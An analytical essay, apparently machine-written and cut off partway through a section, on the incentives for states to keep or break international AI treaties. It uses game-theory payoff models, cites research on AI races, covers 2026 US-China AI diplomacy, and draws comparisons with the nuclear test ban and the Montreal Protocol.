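# What makes international AI treaties hold: fear of risk, reciprocity, verification and national honour compared

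## What would an AI treaty have to survive?

In arms control, states that are usually rivals agree to limit weapons they could otherwise build, test, deploy or use. Some agreements cap the number of weapons, as the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow did. Others ban a whole class of weapon, or only its testing. Each side gives up something because the other gives up the same thing or something of similar worth.

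Nobody has settled what an agreement to limit AI would measure. The parties might cap how capable a system anyone may train. They might instead cap compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems, because a data centre is easier to find than an algorithm. Most proposals respond to the prospect of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The first state to build it might gain a lasting lead over every rival, but might also lose control of it, which would harm the rivals too. A government that believes both outcomes are possible has a reason to sign a limit and a reason to break it.

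States make promises of this kind either as treaties, which bind them under international law, or as political understandings, which do not. Governments sign a treaty, and most then need approval at home (in the United States, from two thirds of the senators present). The text usually sets out how the parties settle doubts and how one of them may leave. In a political understanding, leaders announce an intention in a joint declaration or in separate statements to the press, and any of them can drop it at any time.

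The presidents of China, Russia and the United States issued a political declaration in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. Its four numbered points cover United Nations reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear risk (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). The presidents repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risk, but they set no ceiling or date. The declaration does not mention AI. Vladimir Putin told reporters afterwards that nobody would have to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

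Still, a treaty's legal form has limited effect. No court or police force can compel the United States or China to honour a treaty, so when a party would do better by breaking its word, a ratified text is little easier to enforce than a press statement. The binding form mostly makes the promise more precise, gives it some weight in domestic law, and makes an open breach more damaging to the party that commits it.

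A treaty can fail through lawful withdrawal as well as through cheating. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving the six months' notice that the treaty required. The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 but secretly went on running a large germ-weapons programme. Only the Soviet case counts as defection, which means breaking an agreement, openly or in secret, to gain an advantage over the other parties. Withdrawal also leaves the other parties facing an unrestrained rival, but the notice period gives them some time to respond. That time matters because of the risk of breakout, the arms controllers' term for a defection large enough to gain a decisive lead before the others can respond. Whether a secret breach grows into a breakout depends on the response window, which is the time between the start of the breach and the moment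 when answering it no longer helps. Secret cheating uses up that time while the other parties are still keeping to the limits.

### The choice in four outcomes

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, reduces the problem to two states with two options each. A state can restrain itself by staying within the agreed limit, or it can advance beyond it. Each of the four outcomes has a letter, which stands for its value to the state making the choice.

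| | The other state restrains | The other state advances |
|---|---|---|
| **This state restrains** | C (both restrain) | S (it restrains alone) |
| **This state advances** | T (it cheats alone) | R (both race) |

(Textbooks often write R for the reward of mutual restraint. Here R is the race.)

Suppose, for illustration, that T is 5, C is 3, R is 1 and S is 0. If the other state restrains, this one gets 3 by restraining and 5 by cheating, so it cheats. If the other state advances, this one gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing, so it races. Advancing is therefore the better choice whatever the other state does. The other state faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1, although each would have preferred the 3 from mutual restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it arises because T is greater than C and R is greater than S. Trust does not solve it, because a state certain of its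 rival's restraint would gain 2 by cheating rather than restraining, which is more than the 1 it gains by racing against a racer.

The game changes if T falls from 5 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, perhaps because the state has come to think its own secret project could go badly wrong. If the other side holds back, the state gets 3 for holding back too and only 2 for cheating, so it keeps its word. If the other side races, racing still beats holding back by 1 to 0. Two outcomes are now stable. Either both states hold back because each expects the other to, or both race because each expects the other to race. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. It is a trust problem, since neither government wants to cheat but each may do so out of worry about the other.

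The amount of trust that restraint needs is easy to work out. Let p be the chance, in this state's judgement, that the other restrains. Restraint is then worth pC + (1 − p)S on average, and advancing is worth pT + (1 − p)R. When C is above T, restraint is the better choice if

p > (R − S) / [(C − T) + (R − S)].

With the numbers just given, p must exceed 1/2. If restraining alone would be a disaster because the rival would gain a permanent military lead, so that S is −4 instead of 0, the threshold rises to 5/6. A government that has no desire to cheat can therefore still race if it fears being the only one to stop.

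The two versions of the table call for different treaties. In a trust problem, reassurance may be enough, because each party prefers to keep the limits if it can see that the others are keeping them. In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance alone does nothing, so something has to change the payoffs. The table leaves out a lot, including that governments choose repeatedly and that their ministries disagree. Its letters also stand for what leaders believe, which may be wrong.

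### Four reasons to keep a promise

Fear of risk is short for shared threat perception, the belief among all the main parties that the activity the treaty limits endangers them all. It lowers the value of every outcome in which any state advances, including T, because a state that cheats alone is still endangered by the system it builds. The fear has to be shared because if only one government is afraid, T is unchanged for the other.

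Reciprocity means keeping limits as long as the other side does, and dropping them if it does not. It doesn't change the payoffs in the single-round table, but it adds consequences in later rounds. A side that cheats gets T until the other side responds, after which both get R. Reciprocity therefore works only if the future is long enough for the cheat's later losses to outweigh the early gain, and if the other side responds within the response window. It offers little protection against a breakout.

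Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is complying. It deters mostly by making reciprocity possible, because finding a hidden data centre punishes nobody until some government acts on the finding. In a trust problem, verification also helps because good evidence of compliance raises p. However, it involves a transparency-security trade-off, since inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets.

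National honour is the value that a state or its leaders put on keeping their word for its own sake. People often confuse it with reputation, which is what others expect of a state's promises. A breach that nobody ever discovers leaves the state's reputation untouched, but the leaders who ordered it know they broke their word and lose whatever they valued in having kept it.

A little arithmetic makes the difference plain. Let h be the loss of honour from a breach, r the loss of reputation if the breach becomes known, and d the chance that it does. Against a rival that restrains, cheating pays if

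T − h − d × r > C.

In the first set of numbers, T is 5 and C is 3. If r is 4 and d is 1/4, a state with no sense of honour expects to lose 1 in reputation if it cheats. That leaves it with 4, which is more than C, so it cheats. If the same state has an h of 1.5, cheating leaves it with only 2.5, so it keeps the agreement. If secrecy is perfect, d is zero and the state expects no loss of reputation. Cheating then leaves it with 3.5, so it cheats again; h would have to be above 2 to stop it. These numbers are made up. From the outside, a state that keeps its word out of honour looks the same as one that expects to be caught, and nobody has a reliable way of measuring h for a real government.

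### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Most proposals for an AI treaty begin with the United States and China, which have the leading AI industries. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. By September AI had risen to the top of their agenda, which the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributes to concern about catastrophic risks to humanity. In September the two countries' trade consultations also included a dialogue on AI for the first time, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

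The leaders' summit in Washington followed within days. At its close, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement. Hours later the White House published a fact sheet with two commitments. The governments established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another round due in November, and agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the fact sheet's wording beside the Chinese version. The two match almost word for word, except that the American text calls the subject "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, not superintelligence in the narrower sense. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the new term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue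 amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

Berkowitz found no indication of which incidents would trigger the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* added that no public statement specified who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pressed for the channel before the summit, gave some details of the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. A companion piece, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), noted that the arrangement includes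 no commitment to slow AI development.

In the terms of the table, these promises require very little of anyone. A government may be tempted to stay silent about an embarrassing accident at its laboratory while still hoping for warnings from the other side. But it would gain much less from that than from secretly building a stronger system than its rival's, so a year of good behaviour on the channel would be weak evidence of how either state would treat a real ceiling.

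At Shenzhen in November the leaders went slightly further, at least by the American account. Trump told NBC that the two had agreed on the value of minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent described something more definite, in an interview that Reuters reported and that AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries in full. He said that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Software that picks targets for a small drone without an operator would break the first commitment but probably not the second. A week later neither government had explained how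 the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

It is unclear what happened to the November round of the dialogue. On 17 November, EconoTimes described it as still to come, and the reports from Shenzhen mention the leaders' conversation about AI but no result from a separate session. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The two governments do not accept a binding limit on frontier AI (the most capable systems), or even a political ceiling, in any of these 2026 statements.

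It is also doubtful whether they share a fear. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said that the technology must develop under human control, as ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported in September. The contrast persisted in Shenzhen, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days before the two men met there, Washington had tightened restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military understanding, but he told the same interviewer that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This argument about S treats falling behind as the danger, and a government that thinks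 this way will need a great deal of assurance before it stops.

Written proposals such as Plan A and the draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research nonprofit, go much further than the diplomacy. In July 2026, participants in a short exchange on an internet forum debated whether such an ambitious treaty would last. An optimist expected no secret projects, because governments frightened enough to sign would be too frightened to cheat. A sceptic replied that each state could always gain power over the other by building an AI somewhat stronger than the level that would be best for both. More fear would lead them to agree on a lower ceiling, but creeping above it would still give an advantage. The response was that countries sometimes keep their commitments out of honour, even when they would gain by breaking them. The sceptic said that might be true,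 but it was a separate reason: fear determines where the limit is set, while things like honour, transparency and collusion determine whether it holds. In the table's terms, the optimist thought that enough fear brings T below C, and the sceptic thought that it only moves the ceiling and leaves T larger than C.

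## Does fear of AI remove the reason to cheat?

The answer depends first on how the danger grows as AI becomes more capable. Suppose it grows smoothly. Each of two states chooses a capability level, a, for its AI. It gains g for every unit of its own capability. It also gains r for every unit by which it leads its rival, and loses r for every unit by which it trails. A catastrophe would cost each state L. The probability of one, p, depends only on the more capable of the two systems and equals half the square of that system's level. State i, with state j as its rival, then gets

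g·aᵢ + r·(aᵢ − aⱼ) − L·p, where p = (max a)²/2.

If both states stop at the same level a, neither is ahead and each gets g·a − L·a²/2. This is largest when a is g/L, so g/L is the best ceiling for both. If one state secretly breaks the ceiling while the other keeps to it, the cheat does best at (g + r)/L and gains r²/(2L) compared with complying.

Take g as 1 and r as 0.5 (invented figures, as are the others in this example). When L is 2, the best ceiling is 0.5, and a cheat that goes up to 0.75 gains 0.0625. If both governments become five times as afraid, so that L is 10, the ceiling falls to 0.1, the best breach to 0.15 and the gain from it to 0.0125. These are the payoffs to a state in each of the four outcomes, if a state that advances always goes to the best breach level:

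| | L = 2 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| It cheats alone (T) | 0.3125 | 0.0625 |
| Both restrain (C) | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Both race (R) | 0.1875 | 0.0375 |
| It restrains alone (S) | −0.1875 | −0.0375 |

Every payoff shrinks to a fifth of its size but the order stays the same, so this is a prisoner's dilemma at both levels of fear. In both columns, cheating adds a quarter to what a state gets from the treaty. The sceptic in the forum exchange was therefore right about this case. At the best common ceiling, the benefit of slightly more capability equals the extra danger, so a state that goes just over it gains the full value of being ahead. This holds however severe the danger is, as long as it rises smoothly.

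Fear still helps, because some of the losses from cheating don't shrink along with the stakes. If a government loses 0.02 in honour by breaking its word, it cheats when L is 2 and complies when L is 10.

### A cliff above the ceiling, and a prize beyond it

Now suppose the danger jumps at a known threshold just above the ceiling, say at 0.51 when L is 2. A cheat that stops at the threshold gains only 0.0049. It must cross the threshold to gain the full 0.0625, which isn't worthwhile if the jump adds more than about 3 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. When L is 10, a jump of about an eighth of a percentage point is enough to deter crossing. Fear then removes almost all of the reason to cheat, much as the forum optimist hoped. Negotiators could remove the small remaining gain by setting the ceiling at the threshold.

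But the leaders have to know where the cliff is. If they only suspect that there is one somewhere, each step up slightly raises the chance of going over, so the danger they face is a slope again. (The formula p = a²/2 could describe this case, with p as the chance that a hidden cliff lies at or below a.) Nobody has located such a cliff for AI. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the game theorist Vincent Conitzer doubts that anyone even understands the risks of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors.

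A winner-takes-all prize can make cheating worthwhile even when there is a known cliff where risk jumps. If the jump is 10 percentage points, it lowers a state's expected payoff by 0.2 when L is 2. Without a prize, a state that cheats by going over the cliff is 0.1375 worse off than if it had complied. If whoever is ahead wins a prize worth 0.2, the cheat is 0.0625 better off. If a tiny lead is enough to win, the cheat can get the prize without going near the cliff.

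A model from RAND, an American policy research organisation, has the same two ingredients. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let each of two countries develop AI at a normal pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. Exactly one of them will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The first to get there receives A and the other B. If either has accelerated, both also pay the full cost c. Let x be the chance that a country keeping to the normal pace still beats one that accelerates. Cheating on a slowdown then pays only if

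(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, the left side is 2.4, and a shared cost of 3 is enough to remove the temptation to cheat. If the winner's prize rises to 22, the left side becomes 6, and the same cost is no longer enough. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards.

### How much fear would be enough?

Most models of an AI race, including the RAND model, give each state only two options. This strongly affects whether fear of AI removes the reason to cheat. A state that can only build superintelligence or not build it cannot go slightly over a limit, so a two-option model has a sharp jump between complying and cheating built in. Such a model fits a ban better than a ceiling on capability.

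Even for a ban, opinions differ widely on how much fear is needed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that arms control around superintelligence would be extremely unstable because breakout would be too easy and too tempting. The writer Hunter Ash held that deterrence could work only if the probability of doom were well above 50%. A philosophy teacher who posts on the forum LessWrong as ikaxas quotes and replies to both in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026).

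The reply is a short calculation. A state that builds alone wins if its system stays under control, and everyone is ruined if it does not. If nobody builds, nothing changes, which counts as zero. Building alone is therefore worse than mutual restraint once the probability of ruin exceeds

W / (W + D),

where W is how good winning is and D how bad ruin is. If ruin is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, as Ash supposed. If ruin is nine times as bad, it is 10%, and if ruin is 99 times as bad, 1%. How bad it would be to lose the race to a rival does not enter into it.

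The harm from losing does affect how much a state must trust its rival, though. Suppose that losing is as bad as winning is good, and that ruin is nine times as bad as losing. At an 11% probability of ruin, the state has no wish to cheat if its rival restrains itself, but by the threshold formula for an assurance game, it should restrain itself only if it is about 90% sure that the rival will. At 20%, it needs to be only 44% sure. A state that fears ruin just enough to lose the temptation to cheat therefore still needs great confidence in its rival before it should keep to a ban.

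Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask the same question about a moratorium on superintelligence, and they let one state start ahead. (Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.) They use four variables:

- the capability gap between the leading state and the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything;
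- the cost of losing control of the system, measured against the value of a safe win;
- the uncertainty about whether and how superintelligence can be built, which makes a lead count for less.

Each state either pauses, which makes its system fully safe, or races, which brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. When two states are evenly matched and uncertainty is low, a state that races while its rival pauses wins about 82% of the time.

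The outcome falls into one of four "worlds". The table shows how bad losing control has to be for each to arise, calculated from the paper's formulas for a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty. A value of 1 means that a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good. In the last column, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states acted the same way.

| World | What the states do | Evenly matched | One state well ahead |
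|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to; otherwise both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not arise |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not arise | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

In the subversion world, shared fear does not stop both states from racing. Both put the same cost on catastrophe, but only the leader stops. Racing then raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, which is worth the risk at moderate levels of fear. Less fear is needed when the prize is smaller. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, evenly matched states reach the trust world at a catastrophe cost of 0.8 and safe harmony at 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty also lowers both figures, since a state that is unsure of winning gains less from racing.

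These thresholds are probably too low for a real ban, because the model assumes that one state always wins eventually, even if both pause. Two evenly matched states that both pause each have an even chance of winning safely. Under a moratorium in which nobody was meant to build superintelligence, a state that cheated alone would be certain to win. If each state also valued the moratorium no more than a safe loss, the harm from catastrophe would have to exceed about 5.7, rather than 1.6, to remove the incentive to cheat.

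### Why more danger might not slow a race

According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), the size of the shared danger has no effect on when states deploy AGI. In the paper's model, two states watch the value of AGI rise and each decides when to deploy. Suppose deployment costs 1, the system has an even chance of being safe, and the state that comes second gets nothing. If the system is unsafe, both states lose D.

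Deploying first then beats coming second as soon as the prize is worth 2, but deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize is worth more than 2 + D. If D is 10, states deploy at 2 even though deployment is worthwhile only above 12; if D is 100, only above 102. Tan calls the range between 2 and 2 + D the "suicide region". A larger D widens this region without delaying deployment, because the leader and the follower suffer the same loss, so the loss doesn't change which position is better.

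The danger cancels out because the comparison is between going first and letting the rival go first, with no option in which neither deploys. In the four-outcome table, shared fear lowers T, R and S, where at least one side races, and leaves C, where both hold back, unchanged. If one project is as dangerous as two, fear lowers R and S by the same amount, so a state that expects its rival to race still gains as much by racing too. Fear instead changes the gap between C and T. Tan acknowledges that the RAND model covers the choice before a race begins, while his own covers a race already under way, in which the rival is assumed to accelerate. He also finds that in a nuclear standoff, where holding back means survival, greater danger raises the threshold for striking first.

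So the suicide region is poor evidence that frightened states would break a treaty their rivals were keeping. It does explain why fear would not save them once they believed the treaty had failed. Tan goes further and expects voluntary pauses to achieve little, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. He would make the first to deploy without safety certification forfeit a large deposit, or share the prize, which removes the reason to rush if the follower is guaranteed half.

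Fear can even speed up a race. Suppose a state believes its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance. With D at 10, deploying before its rival is worth an extra 1 to the state, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if there were no prize for winning. This "saviour premium" grows with the danger. A serious AI accident that frightened everyone might therefore lead a government that trusts its own engineers to hurry.

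The incentive to cheat also depends on whether a second project adds to the danger. Conitzer gives each player a benefit of 1 from starting recursive self-improvement, and assumes each process does expected damage of 1.5 to each player. If the damage adds up, a player whose rival has started does better to stay out, at −1.5 rather than −2. Neither player needs to trust the other, because holding back is best whatever the other does. If two processes are no more dangerous than one, joining in gives −0.5 and staying out −1.5, so each player starts if it expects the other to. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if the other didn't, but if one is already burning them, the other may as well light some too.

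### The trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue for a treaty from assumptions close to Tan's. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about survival. They then identify three dangers of a race under those assumptions. Rivals might attack a project that threatened to disarm them. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it, if that state lost control. Even under control, the system would give whoever ran it enormous power at home, which in the United States could end liberal democracy.

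Katzke and Futerman conclude that the AI race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should restrain itself if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

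The result depends heavily on the assumption that states want safety rather than advantage. In the smooth-risk illustration, this means assuming that r is very small when the rival is no threat. There, r matters more than L because the gain from cheating rises with the square of r. Cutting r from 0.5 to 0.1 divides the gain by 25, while making both states five times as afraid divides it only by 5. A government that wants to dominate, or that thinks a lead is the only real safety, has a large r however frightened it is. The danger of attack also deters cheating only if the rival finds out in time. That part of the trust dilemma comes from detection and retaliation, which a state could expect even without any fear of AI.

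Katzke and Futerman also treat domination by a rival as no better than losing control of the AI. In one of their examples, the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. The United States therefore builds, because a Chinese project would end in either Chinese domination or loss of control, which it considers equally bad. If inspections cut the chance of China building to below 10%, the same reasoning would favour restraint.

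*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of AI chips with built-in means of enforcing agreements, also models losing the race as being as bad as catastrophe. It calls this assumption unrealistic, because states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. Dropping the assumption could make defection more tempting in some cases, particularly where the risk of catastrophe is low, because losing the race would be less bad. In the American example, however, dropping it has the opposite effect. The United States would do better to hold back if Chinese dominance were less than half as bad as a loss of control and a Chinese system were sure to stay under China's control.

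Understanding a shared danger doesn't make rivals trust each other. *Racing to Ruin*, a paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia, models two firms whose research creates a known risk of permanent disaster for both (summarised in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 468*). When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing until disaster are both stable.

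### When leaders disagree about the danger

In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present knowledge would kill everyone, including its makers. They think a country that understood this would have no incentive to rush ahead and would want to help enforce a treaty.

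Fear of AI removes the reason to cheat if catastrophe is certain whoever builds it. T, R and S are then all the same disaster, so a state gains nothing by cheating and loses nothing by restraining itself alone. The argument also holds if there is a little doubt about catastrophe. Suppose ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing is as bad as winning is good. For restraint to be the better choice, a state that puts the chance of ruin at 95% needs less than 1% confidence that its rival will also hold back.

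But leaders may never become that sure of disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a reckless state might go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, and that some state may see the odds that way. Such a state would be tempted unless it thought ruin was at least 19 times as bad as winning was good. They consider those odds badly wrong, but well-informed people give estimates across the whole range between 5% and near certainty. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, for instance, put the chance of catastrophe at 20% in 2023, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

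Better information about the risks may not be enough either. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticises the scenario behind Plan A, in which Beijing changes its position once it sees what is at stake. He argues that Chinese leaders might fully understand the hypothetical risks and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to an international project that exposed their research and constrained their armed forces. A shared danger also doesn't settle which country keeps the technological lead.

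In the smooth-risk illustration, suppose one government believes that L is 10 and the other believes it is 2. The frightened government wants a ceiling of 0.1 and the calmer one a ceiling of 0.5. If they settle on 0.1, the calmer government can gain 0.4225 by secretly going to 0.75, nearly seven times what it would gain by breaking a ceiling of 0.5. The frightened government's fear has made the treaty stricter, which gives its partner more reason to cheat. If the frightened government realises this, it may race as well, because its fear doesn't protect it from being left behind.

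To restrain a leader who doesn't share the fear, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a coalition of frightened powers. It would make clear that it regarded any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its members' lives, and would use force if it had to. Their *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* opens with alarm at the prospect of human extinction, but its preamble also has the parties recognise that the treaty's stability "relies on the ability to verify the compliance of all Parties".

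## Have shared dangers made states keep their word?

Researchers can test part of this by paying groups of people to avoid a danger together. In *The collective-risk social dilemma*, Milinski and colleagues (2008) put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, and everyone could see what the others had paid. If the account reached €120 by the end, the players kept their remaining money. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing that money, depending on the group, and they knew the chance from the start.

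A player who contributed a fair share of the target, €20, kept the other €20. In a group that contributed nothing, each player could expect to keep €4 when the risk of loss was 90%, €20 when it was 50% and €36 when it was 10%. Five of the ten groups reached the target at 90% risk, one of ten at 50%, and none at 10%. Greater danger produced more cooperation, but half of the groups at 90% risk still missed the target, most of them narrowly.

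Unlike the players above, most players in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) did not know exactly how much they had to pay to be safe. The 500 students played in groups of ten and bought poker chips, which stood for cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever had bought it. If the group bought fewer chips than a set threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, the players announced how many chips they meant to buy, but they were free to change their minds. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. For the others, a computer drew it at random afterwards from a range centred on 150.

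| Threshold (chips) | Groups sure of avoiding the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Players in every row stood to lose the same €15. The incentive to cheat explains the difference between the rows. Suppose the group is about to buy just enough chips to reach the top of the range, and one player considers buying one expensive chip fewer. That would save €0.95, after the lost return of €0.05. If the range is ten chips wide, the missing chip raises the chance of losing €15 by a tenth, which costs the player €1.50 on average, so the player buys it. If the range is twenty chips wide, the average cost is only €0.75, so the player keeps the money. The other players have the same incentive. Yet if all ten had bought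 16 chips each, each would have ended up €16 better off than in a group that bought none.

This experiment tested the previous section's hidden cliff with real money. In an earlier experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg found that uncertainty about the size of the loss made no difference to cooperation. Barrett's theory, given in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013), is that where the threshold is known and crossing it is bad enough, "nature herself enforces an agreement". For AI, this suggests that finding out at what level of capability the danger begins may do more for a treaty than persuading leaders that a catastrophe would be even worse than they thought.

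Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether a late warning helps, using a ten-round game much like Milinski's with 240 people. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had on average a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 42% for groups that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly received a narrower range. Learning that the threshold was between $84 and $156 did not help them (38%). Learning that it was between $108 and $132 raised their payments to about the level of the groups that knew it from the start, and their chance of success to 61%, although with ten groups in each condition the rise from 42% could be luck. Only two of those ten groups paid the full $132 that would have made them safe, which would have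 cost each player $22. An AI accident that showed the technology to be dangerous, but not at what level of capability, would be more like the vaguer warning.

Although students playing for pocket money aren't governments, they may be a better guide than they seem to how individual leaders would respond. Joshua Kertzer compared parallel experiments on political elites and ordinary citizens, and the effects differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons, according to Guntermann and Lenz in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*. The bigger problem is that the game differs from a treaty between rival states. No player gained power over the others by holding back money, and all of them believed what the experimenter told them about the risk, whereas rival states can gain power by breaking their word and may doubt the danger. But states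 also have safeguards that the players lacked, including inspectors, years in which to respond to each other, and other dealings that a breach could damage. The experiments therefore show that people who fully believe in a shared danger often fail to act on it, but not how often states would fail.

### The test ban after the missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The following June they agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between their capitals. On 5 August 1963 they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, take the response to the crisis as a sign that threats this large can lead even geopolitical rivals to cooperate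 deeply and fairly quickly.

Fear does seem to have helped the two sides reach agreement. Talks on a test ban had begun in 1958 and had stalled over how many inspections Moscow would allow on Soviet soil, since instruments of the time could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The crisis didn't settle that dispute, so negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty and then finished the text in less than two weeks. Radioactive fallout had also alarmed the public since the mid-1950s, so the crisis doesn't fully explain the agreement.

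The evidence that fear made states keep the treaty is much weaker. None of the three signatories tested in the atmosphere again, but they gave up little by stopping. They could still test underground, and both superpowers carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before. Other countries could easily have detected an atmospheric test, and the United States stayed ready to resume its own if the Soviet Union did. In the four-outcome table, T was barely above C, if at all, and a cheat could expect a quick response. France and China, which had not signed, were exposed to the same fallout but went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

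The hotline was even easier to keep, since neither side could gain anything by cutting it. The US and China made two similar promises when they announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The Cuban missile crisis also gave Soviet leaders a reason to build more nuclear weapons. They had backed down while they had far fewer than the Americans, and they were determined not to let that happen again. Their arsenal grew from a few thousand warheads at the time to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s. The crisis was only one cause of that build-up, but it shows how the same scare can make a government more afraid of a weapon and also more afraid of being without it.

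### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 allows a cleaner comparison, because compliance with it got worse and then better while the danger stayed the same. The treaty phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Developing countries, including China, had to stop producing the gases called CFCs by 2010.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka, an American atmospheric scientist, and colleagues reported that emissions of one of these gases, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. Meanwhile the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese manufacturers who admitted to using the gas to make insulating foam.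 The Chinese authorities inspected foam factories and shut down illegal production. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the rise.

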